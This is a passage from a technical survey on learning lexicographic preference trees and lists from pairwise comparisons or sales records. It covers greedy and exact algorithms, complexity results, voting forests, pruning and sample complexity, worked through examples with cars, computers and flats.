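Wilson's definition rules out such trees with two conditions. A value that ties with another value at the same node cannot have a child node, and a node cannot tie all its values. Wilson (2012), in *Importance-based Semantics of Polynomial Comparative Preference Inference*, justifies the first condition by showing that if an attribute takes priority over all the remaining ones and two of its values tie, then all outcomes with either value must tie, whatever values their other attributes take.

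The 2012 paper also gives an exact test for whether a ranking fits a tree with one attribute per node. Whichever values we fix, some remaining attribute must have "overall importance", meaning that when two outcomes differ on it, the other remaining attributes cannot affect which one wins. The seasonal traveller's ranking fails this test before we fix any values, because the choice between summer and winter depends on the place, and the choice between coast and mountains depends on the season. Ties and missing attributes therefore cannot make up for the restriction to one attribute per node.

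A node that holds both season and place can represent the ranking, with the two good combinations tied above the two bad ones. But every combination then ties with another, so the node cannot have children. If the traveller also cares a little about whether the hotel has a pool, we have to add the pool to the same node, which then ranks eight combinations instead of four. Each further binary attribute that could break the remaining ties doubles the number again. Combining attributes in one node therefore works well only when the context comes near the end of a path.

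The earlier definition by Booth and colleagues offers another solution, because it allows a node to split the tree without a preference rule. Season can then be at the root only as context, so holidays in different seasons are incomparable. For the traveller whose employer sets the dates, this tree represents exactly what the choices reveal.

The drawback is that the result is no longer a ranking in levels. The summer coast is preferred to the summer mountains, but both are incomparable with the winter coast, which would have to share a rank with each of them even though their ranks differ. Booth and colleagues state that incomparable outcomes can share a rank in all their trees, but this claim fails when an inner node has no rule, as in this example.

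### Relevant to what?

Yaman and colleagues define relevance for fixed lists of binary attributes whose better value is already known. A list orders a subset of the attributes by importance. Attributes in that subset are relevant with respect to the list, and all others are irrelevant. Two objects tie if they agree on every relevant attribute. Because relevance depends on the list and not on the person whose preferences it models, an attribute can be irrelevant in one list and relevant in another that fits the same data.

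An example from their paper has five attributes and three observed choices:

| Choice | Attributes that favour the chosen object | Attributes that favour the other object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5 | 1, 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4, 5 |

There are 326 possible lists, including the empty one. Of these, 31 are consistent with the choices if ties are allowed, and 26 rank the chosen object strictly higher every time. In all 26, attribute 3 comes before attribute 1, and attributes 4 and 5 either come after attribute 1 or are absent. Attribute 2 can go anywhere or be left out. The shortest of these lists has only attributes 3 and 1 and the longest have all five, so the three choices are not enough to determine whether attributes 2, 4 and 5 matter to the person.

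In a fixed list, an attribute can only be a criterion, so it is irrelevant to a person's true preferences if it never decides a pair. In a tree, an irrelevant attribute must also never be a condition. The seasonal traveller doesn't prefer either season, but a program that removed season for that reason would lose the information it needs to choose between the coast and the mountains.

An attribute can also be relevant on one path and irrelevant on another. A path can end after testing certain values without changing the ranking exactly when all outcomes that share those values are equivalent, a case described in Wilson's 2012 paper. If the car tree describes its buyer correctly, transmission is irrelevant for minivans and sedans but not for sport cars. Adding it to the minivan path could not improve the ranking and might separate minivans that the buyer ranks equally, but removing it from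 the whole tree would merge the manual and automatic sport cars into one class of twelve.

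## How is a tree learned from examples?

A learning program starts with a set of comparisons and has to find a tree that could have produced them. Booth and colleagues do this with a greedy algorithm, which builds the tree from the root down and never goes back to change a node.

### Building a consistent tree

At each node, the algorithm looks only at the undecided examples. These are the examples whose two outcomes both reach the node and have the same values for every attribute above it. It then takes these steps:

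1. Find an attribute that is not yet on the path, and an order on its values, that contradict none of the undecided examples. An attribute contradicts an example if the two outcomes differ on it and the order favours the rejected one.
2. If no such attribute exists, stop and report failure.
3. Otherwise, put the attribute at the node and set aside the examples it decides.
4. If the tree may have conditional importance and the remaining examples have different values for this attribute, add a branch for each value. Otherwise, add a single edge.
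5. Repeat at each new node until every path contains every attribute.

The class of tree determines whether the order in the first step can depend on the attributes above the node. If an attribute has more than two values, the program must also check for cycles. For example, no order on colours fits three examples with red preferred to blue, blue to green, and green to red.

Booth and colleagues' computer shopper might supply these five examples:

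| Example | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow laptop with a writer | black laptop with a writer |
| 2 | black desktop with a writer | yellow desktop with a writer |
| 3 | yellow laptop with a reader | black laptop with a reader |
| 4 | black desktop with a reader | yellow desktop with a reader |
| 5 | black desktop with a writer | yellow desktop with a reader |

Suppose the program is searching for a fixed list and always tries type first, then colour, then drive. No example compares a laptop with a desktop, so type can go at the root with either order. Colour can't come next, because yellow is preferred in example 1 and black in example 2. The drive can, because only example 5 involves different drives, and the writer is preferred there. Only colour is left for the last node, and examples 1 to 4 still conflict on it. The algorithm reports failure, and in fact no fixed list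 orders all five examples correctly.

If the program is allowed to use conditional preferences, colour can follow type after all. The table for colour has two rows, with yellow first for laptops and black first for desktops, and these preferences match all five examples. The drive goes last, with its values in an arbitrary order. If the program happens to put laptops before desktops and writers before readers, the result is the UICP tree from the earlier table of classes.

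Type is at the root because no example contradicted it. As with season in the traveller's tree, the examples support type only as a condition, so the order of its values is arbitrary. Yet that order decides more than half of all pairs of computers. Booth and colleagues mention that a practical program could end a path once all the examples there are decided. This would remove the drive from the tree but leave type at the root.

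The next set of examples lets the program split the tree. Examples 1, 4 and 5 stay the same. In example 2, the shopper now prefers a yellow laptop with a writer to a yellow one with a reader, and in example 3, a yellow desktop with a writer to a black desktop with a reader. After putting type at the root, the program makes one branch for laptops and one for desktops. On the laptop branch, it chooses colour and then the drive. On the desktop branch, the shopper prefers the yellow computer in example 3 but the black one in examples 4 and 5, so the program has to put the drive before colour. The result is the shopper's own CICP tree.

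Another tree, a single path with type, then drive, then colour, also orders all five examples correctly if its colour table has separate rows for laptops and desktops. The two trees rank a yellow laptop with a reader and a black laptop with a writer in opposite orders. The algorithm found the shopper's tree only because it tried colour before the drive.

### Dead ends and the one hard class

The order in which the program tries attributes affects the tree it finds, but for most classes it doesn't affect whether the program finds one. Booth and colleagues prove this by rearranging trees. Suppose that some consistent tree extends the part built so far and has colour at the next node, but the program puts the drive there instead. We can move the drive up to that node in the consistent tree and keep the rest in the same order. There are then two kinds of undecided example:

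- If the two outcomes have different drives, the new node decides the example correctly, because the program has already checked that the drive contradicts no undecided example.
- If the two outcomes have the same drive, moving the drive makes no difference, and the same attribute decides the example as before.

The rearranged tree is therefore also consistent, so the program can still complete the tree after its choice. The same argument applies at every later node.

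The argument fails for CIUP trees, because moving an attribute up one path may require the opposite local preference to the one it has on another path. Booth and colleagues give four examples that show this:

| Example | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow laptop with a writer | black laptop with a reader |
| 2 | yellow laptop with a writer | yellow laptop with a reader |
| 3 | black desktop with a reader | yellow desktop with a writer |
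| 4 | black desktop with a writer | yellow desktop with a reader |

A CIUP tree with type at the root fits all the examples if it always prefers black and writers, and checks the drive first for laptops and colour first for desktops. But if the program fills in the laptop branch first, it can choose colour there with yellow preferred, because example 1 allows this. Both desktop examples then contradict the preference for yellow, so the program can't use colour on that branch. It can't use the drive either, because the preferred computer has a reader in example 3 and a writer in example 4.

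Deciding whether a consistent CIUP tree exists is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in all cases is unlikely to exist. The hard part is choosing the local preferences, and if these are already known, the greedy algorithm works again. In their proof, Booth and colleagues add enough attributes to give every example its own branch. Each example then needs only one attribute whose preferred value belongs to the preferred outcome, since that attribute can come first on the branch. The problem becomes finding a single set of local preferences that gives every example at least one such attribute. For binary attributes, this is equivalent to the satisfiability problem from logic. Each attribute is a true-or-false variable, and each example requires at least one of several variables to have the right value.

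The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a consistent tree exists when all attributes are binary. "Polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

| | Local preferences known in advance | Unconditional preferences | Conditional preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional importance | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Conditional importance | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |

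The algorithm is fast even for CICP trees, which can have exponentially many nodes, because it makes separate branches only if undecided examples remain for more than one of them. No example can follow two branches, so the tree never has more leaves than there are examples. With 100 examples and 20 binary attributes, the tree has at most 100 paths of 20 nodes each, or 2,000 nodes, compared with over a million in a fully branched tree.

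### When examples conflict

The greedy algorithm is not robust to errors in the data, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge, and a single wrong label can make it fail. If no tree is consistent with all the examples, a natural goal is to order as many of them correctly as possible. Schmitt and Martignon showed that this is hard for fixed lists with known local preferences. Booth and colleagues extended the result to all six of their classes, and Liu and Truszczynski extended it to PLP-trees. The problem is hard because once an attribute decides an example, rightly or wrongly, attributes below it cannot change the result. The value of placing an attribute at a given level therefore depends on which attributes are above it.

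In their 2016 paper, Liu and Truszczynski therefore use a greedy approximation. At each node, the program picks the attribute and local preference that correctly order the most remaining examples. It then removes all the examples that the attribute decides, including those it orders incorrectly, and repeats this until no examples remain. A path with no examples left ends in a leaf, so the result can be a partial tree.

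Moussa (2019), in *On learning and visualizing lexicographic preference trees*, gives ten comparisons of cars on which this approach does badly. The cars differ in price, colour and make. One example prefers a cheap white Nissan to an expensive white Nissan, and another has the opposite preference, so no list can get more than nine right. Each attribute would do as follows at the root:

| Attribute | Best order | Right | Wrong | Tied |
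|---|---|---|---|---|
| price | average > cheap > expensive | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| colour | black > green > white | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| make | Toyota > Honda > Nissan | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The greedy program chooses price first because price decides six examples correctly. Price leaves only one example undecided, and colour decides it correctly, so the final score is seven out of ten. A better list starts with make, which decides five examples, all correctly. Colour then decides two of the remaining five correctly, and price gets two of the last three right if it ranks expensive cars above cheap ones. That list scores nine out of ten.

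Schmitt and Martignon's greedy algorithm, which Yaman and colleagues use as a baseline, picks the attribute with the fewest mistakes instead. On the ten cars, this rule finds the better list. It also finds a consistent list whenever one exists. Counting correct answers does not guarantee this. Suppose a flat-hunter cares about location first and price second. In two examples, the flats have the same location and the flat-hunter prefers the cheaper one. In a third, the flat-hunter prefers an expensive central flat to a cheap outer one. Price gets two examples right and one wrong, while location gets one right and none wrong. Counting correct answers therefore puts price at the root and gets the third example wrong, although a list with location first orders all three correctly.

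But counting mistakes can put an attribute at the root even if no example tests it, because an untested attribute causes no mistakes. This happened with the type of computer.

Liu and Truszczynski use one version of their algorithm for single-path trees and another for branching trees. The branching version splits the remaining examples by their value for the chosen attribute and continues separately on each branch. In a CIUP tree, the first node to use an attribute fixes its local preference throughout the tree, so the result depends on the order in which the program fills in the nodes. Liu and Truszczynski tried filling them in level by level and path by path.

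### Finding the best tree exactly

A program can also search for the tree that orders the most examples correctly. Liu and Truszczynski do this with answer-set programming, in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and what to maximise, and a general-purpose solver does the search. One part of their program lists the attributes, values, outcomes and examples, and the other contains the rules for a valid tree and the objective. The running time grows exponentially with the number of examples, and the search could exceed a two-minute limit with only 250.

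*Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* (Moussa and Liu, 2019) finds the best fixed list by dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and reuses the answers. This works because which examples reach an attribute depends on the attributes above it but not on their order. For example, two cars remain tied after price and make if they agree on both, whichever the list checks first.

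Let T(S) be the largest number of examples that a list of the attributes in set S can order correctly. Some attribute X must come last in the best such list, so

T(S) = max over X in S of [T(S without X) + c(X, S)],

where c(X, S) is the number of examples that X can order correctly among those whose outcomes agree on all the other attributes in S. The program calculates T for single attributes first, then for pairs, then for larger sets. It finds the best order on each attribute's values in the same way, by trying each value in last place and looking up the best order for the others.

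For the ten cars, the calculation goes as follows:

| Attributes | Most examples right | Attribute in last place |
|---|---|---|
| price | 6 | price |
| colour | 5 | colour |
| make | 5 | make |
| price and colour | 7 | either |
| price and make | 8 | price |
| colour and make | 7 | colour |
| all three | 9 | price |

We recover the list by starting from the bottom row. Price comes last, and of the remaining two, colour comes after make. The best list is therefore make, colour, price, with price last even though it is the best single attribute.

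Considering sets of attributes instead of orders of importance saves no work with three attributes, which have seven sets and six orders, but 20 attributes have about a million sets and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of examples. Moussa and Liu used data sets of up to a million comparisons over ten attributes with five values each, and the exact method was faster than their greedy program on the largest data sets. The main limit is the number of attributes, because the program has to store a result for every subset, and 30 attributes have over a billion subsets.

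Moussa and Liu also tried a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random lists, keeps the 50 that order the most examples correctly, and makes new lists by shuffling the attributes or the values of one attribute. After 100 generations, it returns a good list but not necessarily the best one. It took longer than the exact method at every size they tested.

An exact search for the best fit gives no reason to choose a shorter list. Adding an attribute to the bottom of a list affects only examples that are still tied, and this can always be done without getting fewer of them right. Leaving attributes out therefore requires a separate rule, such as the limits on tree size that Liu and Truszczynski studied in 2015.

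### Learning from recorded choices

A car manufacturer knows which cars its customers bought but usually not which ones they rejected. In 2018, Fargier and colleagues showed how to learn a tree from such a sales history. They assume that customers have a hidden ranking of the outcomes and that each outcome is at least as likely to appear in the history as any ranked below it. Customers may not get their first choice because it is unavailable, an advertisement influences them, or they struggle to take in all the options.

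The program looks for a tree that gives the recorded choices the lowest mean rank. This target makes sense because, under the assumption, no ranking has a lower expected rank than the hidden one. Any other ranking would give some likely outcomes worse ranks and some unlikely outcomes better ones. Fargier and colleagues define a tree's ranking loss as its expected rank minus that of the hidden ranking, divided by the number of outcomes. The hidden ranking's expected rank is unknown but the same for every candidate tree, so the program can ignore it and minimise the mean rank of the recorded choices.

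Mean rank also gives more weight to popular outcomes. Standard distances between rankings penalise a mistake at the bottom as much as one at the top, but a recommender system mainly needs the top to be right, and a sales history contains little information about products that few people buy.

To choose the root, the program counts. One example in the 2018 paper has 45 recorded choices and two attributes, which we can picture as the colour and transmission of a car:

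| Colour | Manual | Automatic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| blue | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| grey | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 24 | 21 | 45 |

The totals determine the local preferences, which are red, then blue, then grey, and manual before automatic. Red automatic cars rank above blue and grey manual ones if colour is at the root, and below them if transmission is. The history contains 9 red automatic cars, compared with an average of (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 for blue manual and grey manual cars, so colour goes at the root.

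The resulting tree ranks the six kinds of car in order of sales. The mean rank of the 45 choices is 140/45 ≈ 3.11, compared with 145/45 ≈ 3.22 if transmission is at the root.

For fixed lists, the best solution requires only sorting. If all attributes are binary, Fargier and colleagues proved that the list with the lowest mean rank orders the attributes by how often their most popular value appears. In 2022, Fargier and colleagues extended this to attributes with any number of values. The program scores each attribute by taking the average number of values more popular than the chosen one and dividing it by the number of values minus one. The attribute with the lowest score goes first. Colour scores (15 × 1 + 11 × 2) / 45 / 2 ≈ 0.41, and transmission scores 21/45 ≈ 0.47. (The printed formula counts the most popular value as 1 instead of 0, but the derivation works only with 0.)

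Finding the best fixed list is therefore easy with recorded choices but NP-hard with conflicting comparisons. This is because each attribute of a fixed list contributes separately to an outcome's rank, whereas its contribution to a comparison depends on all the attributes above it. The 2022 paper conjectures that minimising the mean rank is NP-hard for branching trees.

The 2018 algorithm builds branching trees greedily. At each node, it uses only the recorded choices that match the values on the path so far, and it splits the tree only if every branch would keep a minimum number of these choices. Fargier and colleagues set this minimum at 20 when applying the algorithm to 27,088 sales of one type of Renault car with 48 attributes, so no tree could have more than 1,354 paths. Because the sales came from many customers with different tastes, they also divided the sales into clusters of similar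 cars and learned a separate tree for each cluster.

The method depends on sales reflecting preferences. If dealers stock few red cars, red will rank low however many people wanted one. An attribute that buyers never think about can also end up at the root. Suppose 95% of the cars sold have a spare wheel because the factory fits one as standard. The counts for this attribute are more lopsided than those for colour or transmission, so the method would put it at the root.

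### Voting over many trees

When many trees fit the examples, a program can take a vote among them instead of choosing one. Yaman and colleagues propose two ways to do this. We can apply both to their example from the previous section, where 31 lists fit three observed choices.

The first is variable voting, in which several attributes can share a level of importance. To compare two objects, the program finds the most important level at which they differ. Each attribute that differs at that level votes for the object with the better value, and the majority wins. All attributes start at level 1. Whenever the vote does not favour the object the person chose, the attributes that voted against that object move down one level.

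| Choice | Votes for the chosen object | Votes against | Levels of attributes 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | none | 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4, 5 | 2, 1, 1, 3, 3 |

A second pass through the choices changes nothing, so attributes 2 and 3 stay at the top, followed by attribute 1, then attributes 4 and 5. Every full list that follows this order is consistent with the choices. Attribute 2 is at the top only because it has never voted against a chosen object. An irrelevant attribute moves down only when it votes for the wrong object, so with few examples it can stay high enough to vote when it should not. Yaman and colleagues proved that a relevant attribute never falls below its true position, and that with enough observations the relevant attributes end up in the right order.

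Their second method is model voting, which gives each consistent list a vote. Suppose two new objects differ only in that the first has the better value of attribute 2 and the second has the better value of attribute 5. Of the 31 consistent lists, 20 prefer the first object, 7 prefer the second, and 4 tie them. Variable voting gives the same answer because it places attribute 2 above attribute 5. But it doesn't show the disagreement, since its levels exclude lists that put attribute 1 above attribute 2.

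With more attributes, there are too many consistent lists to count one by one, so the program takes a random sample. It builds each list by repeatedly adding an attribute that contradicts no remaining choice. Once no choices remain, any continuation is consistent, and the program stores all the resulting lists as one entry. For example, after attributes 3 and 1, any number of the other three can follow in any order, which gives 16 lists. A formula counts how many of the 16 rank each object higher, so the program doesn't have to write them out.

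Liu and Truszczynski apply voting to partial trees. Following the random forests used in classification, they learn 5,000 trees, each from 50 examples drawn at random from the training data. One outcome beats another if more trees prefer it, and trees that tie the two have no effect. Because each tree needs only 50 examples, exact search by answer-set programming becomes practical again. However, a forest is not compact. It has no single order of importance that a person could read, and every comparison means using thousands of trees.

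Majority voting can also produce cycles, even though each tree gives a proper ranking. Suppose three trees each test one attribute, which is price, location or size, and rank these flats:

| Flat | Price | Location | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | best | worst | middle |
| Y | middle | best | worst |
| Z | worst | middle | best |

X beats Y on price and size, Y beats Z on price and location, and Z beats X on location and size. The forest therefore has no best flat, although it can still compare any two of them. Liu and Truszczynski say they constructed their data sets to prevent such cycles. The class labels guarantee that the examples contain no cycles, but that alone does not prevent cycles in the learned trees' votes.

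In *Preference learning and optimization for partial lexicographic preference forests over combinatorial domains*, Liu and Truszczynski use forests of small trees and combine the trees' rankings into a single order with voting rules. One such rule, the Borda score described earlier, always gives a single order because it adds up points instead of comparing outcomes in pairs. In the example with three flats, each gets three points, so all three tie.

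## How are unneeded attributes found and removed?

The algorithms in the previous section search for a tree that fits the examples, and leave attributes out only if they run out of examples. A program designed to leave attributes out needs either a limit on the size of the tree or a penalty for each part of it.

### The smallest consistent tree

In 2015, Liu and Truszczynski posed the exact problem of finding a tree that is consistent with a set of examples and within a size limit, for several classes of PLP-tree. Without the limit, the greedy algorithm quickly finds a consistent tree in every class except CIUP. The limit makes the problem hard even for fixed lists.

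A flat-hunter compares each of six flats with a basic flat that has no extras. All seven have the same price and location, and the flat-hunter prefers each of the six to the basic flat.

| Example | Extras of the flat that beats the basic one |
|---|---|
| 1 | lift, balcony |
| 2 | lift, balcony, garden |
| 3 | lift, garden |
| 4 | parking, balcony |
| 5 | parking, balcony, cellar |
| 6 | parking, cellar |

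Each extra is a yes-or-no attribute. The basic flat follows the path on which every answer is "no", and any other flat leaves that path at the first extra it has. A tree can therefore decide an example only if at least one extra from that row is on the "no" path. Conversely, if a set of extras includes at least one from every row, a fixed list of those extras that ranks "yes" above "no" orders all six examples correctly. The smallest such set is lift and parking.

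Finding the smallest set with a member in every row is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. Any hitting set problem translates into examples like these, so learning a consistent tree with a limit on path length is NP-hard in all four classes. The problem is no easier when the limit is on the total number of attributes, nodes or table entries, because in this example the same short list is the smallest consistent tree by each of those measures.

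The greedy methods don't find it. Counting correct answers puts the balcony at the root, because it decides four examples. The remaining examples, 3 and 6, have no extra in common, so the list ends up with three attributes. Counting wrong answers doesn't help either, because none of the five extras gives any.

Whether the program can delete the unneeded attribute afterwards depends on which others it chose. If it chose the lift and parking after the balcony, it can delete the balcony and still order every example correctly. If it chose the garden and the cellar instead, deleting any of the three attributes leaves an example undecided, even though a shorter list of just the lift and parking would order every example correctly. A program can therefore delete attributes until no more can be removed and still be left with only attributes that the person doesn't care about.

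Exhaustive search works if the limit on the number of attributes is low. Twenty attributes have 1,140 subsets of three, and the greedy algorithm can quickly check whether a consistent list exists for each subset. But the 48 attributes in the Renault data have about 6.5 billion subsets of ten.

If the examples conflict, each further attribute can be judged by how many more of them it lets the model fit. For fixed lists, Moussa and Liu's dynamic programming table already contains these counts. In the ten car comparisons from the previous section, the model fits one fewer example without colour, but the table can't show whether that example reflects a real preference or a mistake.

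Strict examples can show that a tree needs an attribute, but never that an attribute is unneeded, because adding one at the bottom of a consistent tree leaves it consistent. Ties can show that an attribute is unneeded. If the flat-hunter calls two flats equally good and they differ only in the balcony, no tree that reproduces this tie can test the balcony on their path. The algorithms of Liu and Truszczynski don't use such examples.

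### Explaining rankings with few attributes

So far the attributes have been known in advance. In *How Hard is it to Explain Preferences Using Few Boolean Attributes?*, Anzinger, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from rankings alone and look for the smallest number of attributes that could explain them. In their Boolean attribute model, each option either has or lacks each attribute, and each person cares about some of the attributes. A person prefers whichever option has more of the attributes they care about, and all of those attributes count equally.

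Counting requires more attributes than a lexicographic list to rank the same number of options. To rank twelve flats without ties, a person needs twelve different scores, which takes at least eleven attributes. A fixed lexicographic list of four yes-or-no attributes can rank sixteen flats. Counting can require even more attributes when people disagree. If one person ranks an option below three others, it must lack at least three attributes that person cares about. If someone else ranks the same option above three others, it must have at least three attributes the second person cares about, so the model needs at least six.

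Anzinger and colleagues proved that a program can decide in linear time whether two attributes are enough to explain everyone's preferences. For three or more attributes, the problem is NP-complete, even if each person has compared only two options. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether the points in a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points never share a colour. Each point becomes an option, and each colour becomes an attribute. Some extra options and comparisons ensure that no point has more than one attribute. For each link, one person prefers the first point to the second and another person has the opposite preference, so each point must have an attribute that the other lacks. Three attributes can therefore explain all the preferences exactly when three colours are enough for the network.

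The problem is easier when some part of it is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time grows steeply only with one chosen quantity, the parameter, and polynomially with everything else. Finding the smallest Boolean attribute model is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of options, and also in the number of people and attributes combined. For two people, it takes linear time. It is not known whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of people alone.

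A recommender system's catalogue usually lists the options' attributes, so the system only needs to find out which ones a person cares about. Anzinger and colleagues also consider the case where a machine-learning model takes the person's place and the goal is to find the features behind its decisions. Finding which of the known attributes matter is NP-hard even with one person, but fixed-parameter tractable in the number of attributes, because a program can try every subset. There are about a million subsets for 20 attributes and 281 trillion for 48.

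In this model, an extra attribute can make the fit worse. Suppose someone prefers a restaurant that takes cards and has vegan options to one that has vegan options, a terrace and parking. If all four attributes count, the second restaurant wins by three to two, but if only cards and vegan options count, the first wins by two to one. The program therefore has to leave something out to fit this choice. Adding attributes to a lexicographic list never makes the fit worse in this way, so learning one requires a separate rule for when to stop.

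### Stopping early

Learning usually stops when no undecided examples remain. This works well on clean data. If a flat-hunter cares about only three of twenty yes-or-no attributes, those three decide every strict preference, so a list that starts with them stops after the third.

It works less well if the flat-hunter has to pick a winner every time. On random pairs of flats, the three attributes that matter to them all tie in one case out of eight. In 250 comparisons, that makes about 31 arbitrary answers, which the program treats like any others. Each attribute it adds settles roughly half of the remaining examples, so the list grows by about five irrelevant attributes. With 2,500 comparisons and the same preferences, it grows by about eight.

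The rule also does nothing about unneeded attributes near the top. In the example of the six flats, the program stops as soon as it has decided all six, with the balcony still at the root.

For the Renault data, Fargier and colleagues required at least 20 recorded choices per branch, which also limits the number of nodes. With a minimum of τ choices per branch, a tree learned from |H| choices over n attributes has at most n|H|/τ nodes, or about 65,000 here. The learned trees had about 2,300 nodes with one attribute per node, and only 90 when a node could hold up to three.

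Part of that reduction comes from grouping attributes into fewer nodes. A single path through 48 attributes takes 48 nodes with one attribute per node and 16 with three, but each of the 16 nodes then needs a table that ranks eight or more combinations of values.

This minimum limits the number of branches but not the length of the paths, so every car still goes through all 48 attributes. A program could apply the same minimum to path length by adding an attribute only if at least 20 undecided examples remain. With the 250 forced choices, the list would typically stop after four attributes, only one of which is unneeded. But it would also stop after about four for someone who cares about six, leaving out some attributes that matter to them.

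### A price for every node

Another approach is to learn a large tree first and then cut it back. Fargier and colleagues do this with a score that weighs fit against size:

S = −|H| · r − c · |L|.

Here |H| is the number of recorded choices, r is their mean rank divided by the number of outcomes, |L| is the number of nodes, and c is the penalty for each node. The program works up from the bottom of the tree. At each node with several branches, it redirects all the node's edges to the subtree for the preferred value and keeps the change if this raises the score.

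Suppose a shop has records of 100 computers sold. They differ in type, colour, drive and screen, with two values each, so there are 16 kinds. The learned tree splits at the root into laptops and desktops, with three nodes on each branch, which makes seven nodes. Pruning sends the desktops down the laptop branch and leaves four. With c = 1, the scores might be:

| Tree | Nodes | Mean rank out of 16 | r | Score |
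|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 7 | 3.20 | 0.20 | −20 − 7 = −27 |
| After pruning | 4 | 3.52 | 0.22 | −22 − 4 = −26 |

The program keeps the smaller tree. The laptops have the same ranks as before, so the desktops account for the whole loss. If 20 of the 100 computers were desktops, they fell by an average of 1.6 places. A branch is harder to prune when it is based on more data. With 1,000 sales and the same mean ranks, the scores would be −207 and −224, and the program would keep the split.

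After pruning, type is still at the root and still puts laptops above desktops, and all four attributes are still on every path. Type has lost only its role as a condition, because colour, drive and screen now have the same order and preferred values for both types. The trees that Fargier and colleagues learn are always complete, so their pruning can make a tree smaller without making any path shorter. Their finding that pruning helped on artificial data, but did not seem to help on the Renault sales, is therefore evidence about having fewer conditions, not about using fewer attributes per path.

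The score could also be used to remove criteria if tied outcomes were given a rank, such as the average of the places they share. The screen is at the bottom of the pruned tree. Removing it would tie each pair of computers that differ only in their screens and raise the mean rank by ½ − f, where f is the share of buyers who chose the less popular screen. If the buyers were split 60 to 40, the loss from the higher mean rank would be 100 × 0.1/16 ≈ 0.6 points, less than the penalty for one node, so the screen should be removed. If they were split 90 to 10, the loss would be 2.5 points, and the screen should be kept.

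With 100 choices and c = 1, this version of the score could never keep more than five yes-or-no attributes in a list, because even an attribute on which all the buyers agree is worth only 0.78 points at the sixth level. It would also favour attributes with lopsided counts, so it could keep the standard spare wheel from the previous section and drop an attribute that divides buyers evenly.

The penalty c has no natural value, so it has to depend on the data. In the Renault data, a tree with one attribute per node had a normalised mean rank of 1.2%, or about 325 points over 27,088 sales. At c = 1, the penalty for its nodes would be about 2,300 points. The same c prunes gently in the computer shop, but here it would dominate the score.

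### Keeping every simplest model

Each of these methods produces one model, even if several equally small ones fit the examples. In *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022) look for all of them. Their models are sums rather than trees. An option's value is the sum of terms, each a number for one attribute or for a combination of attributes that occur together. In one of their examples, four attributes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but having the first three together subtracts 10. Five terms describe these preferences, whereas a model with a term for every combination of up to three attributes would need 14.

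The simplest model is the one whose largest combination has the fewest attributes. Among models that are equal in this respect, it is the one with the fewest terms. The search works like this:

1. Start with no terms, and use linear programming to check whether any numbers for the current terms fit all the comparisons.
2. If none do, the solution identifies a group of comparisons that the current terms can't satisfy together.
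3. Try each term that could resolve this conflict, and repeat the check with that term added.
4. Abandon a model once it is less simple than the best one found so far, and keep all the models that tie for simplest.

Suppose a flat-hunter is comparing three flats. The first has a lift and a balcony and is on a quiet street, the second has parking and is on a busy road, and the third has a lift and is on a busy road. The flat-hunter prefers the first to each of the others. A model with one term can explain both choices, because the flat-hunter may either like balconies or dislike busy roads. (The paper lists two-term models for these comparisons, but one-term models are simpler by its own criteria.) Liking lifts can't explain the choice of the first flat over the third, because both have one. A bonus for having a lift and a balcony together would explain both choices, but it combines two attributes,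 so the single-attribute models are preferred.

A program that returns one model would have to choose between the balcony and the road without evidence. Gilbert and colleagues instead put the terms of all the simplest models into one model. In this example, it has terms for both the balcony and the road, and the comparisons show only that a flat with a balcony on a quiet street scores higher than one without a balcony on a busy road. The model predicts a preference only if all the numbers that fit the comparisons give the same preference. It therefore ranks the first flat above the second, but makes no prediction between a flat with a balcony on a busy road and one without a balcony on a quiet street.

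The combined model is larger than either of the simplest models, but it is a more careful way to remove attributes. It leaves out lifts and parking because neither of the simplest models uses them, and it keeps both the balcony and the road until a further comparison distinguishes between them. Its predictions also never contradict those of either simplest model.

The search takes a lot of computation because the number of possible terms doubles with each added attribute. The five attributes in the paper's tests give 31 possible terms, and twenty would give over a million.

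The method also misses some of the uncertainty, because it ignores any model even slightly larger than the simplest. An example from Yaman and colleagues, with five attributes and three observed choices, shows how this could matter for fixed lists. Only one two-attribute list, attribute 3 followed by attribute 1, ranks the chosen object strictly higher every time. A program that kept all the shortest lists would keep only that one and drop attribute 2 without indicating any uncertainty, although longer lists that start with attribute 2 fit the same choices equally well.

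## How many examples does a compact tree need?

In the example from Yaman and colleagues, 26 lists rank the chosen object strictly higher in all three observed choices but disagree about other choices. More examples would rule out more of the wrong lists. The number needed depends on the class of models the program chooses from. We can estimate this number by measuring how flexible the class is or by counting its models.

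### How flexible is the class?

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of models is the largest number of pairs of outcomes that the models can order in every possible way. Three pairs, for instance, have 2³ = 8 possible sets of answers. If the class has a model for each of the eight, some model will fit even if the person answered by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit to those three pairs is no evidence that the model is right.

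Schmitt and Martignon proved that fixed lists over n binary attributes have a VC dimension of exactly n. An example with three attributes shows why it is at least n. When a flat with a lift, a balcony and parking is compared with three flats that each lack a different one of these, each comparison depends only on the local preference for the missing attribute. A fixed list can have any combination of these three preferences, so it can produce any combination of outcomes. The dimension can't be higher because a fixed list is a special case of a weighted sum, and weighted sums of n attributes have VC dimension n.

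Knowing the local preferences in advance barely reduces this flexibility. If one flat lacks only the lift and another lacks only one other extra, the choice between them depends on whether the lift matters more than that extra. There are n − 1 such pairs, and a list can put each of the other extras above or below the lift, so the order of importance alone can match any answers to them.

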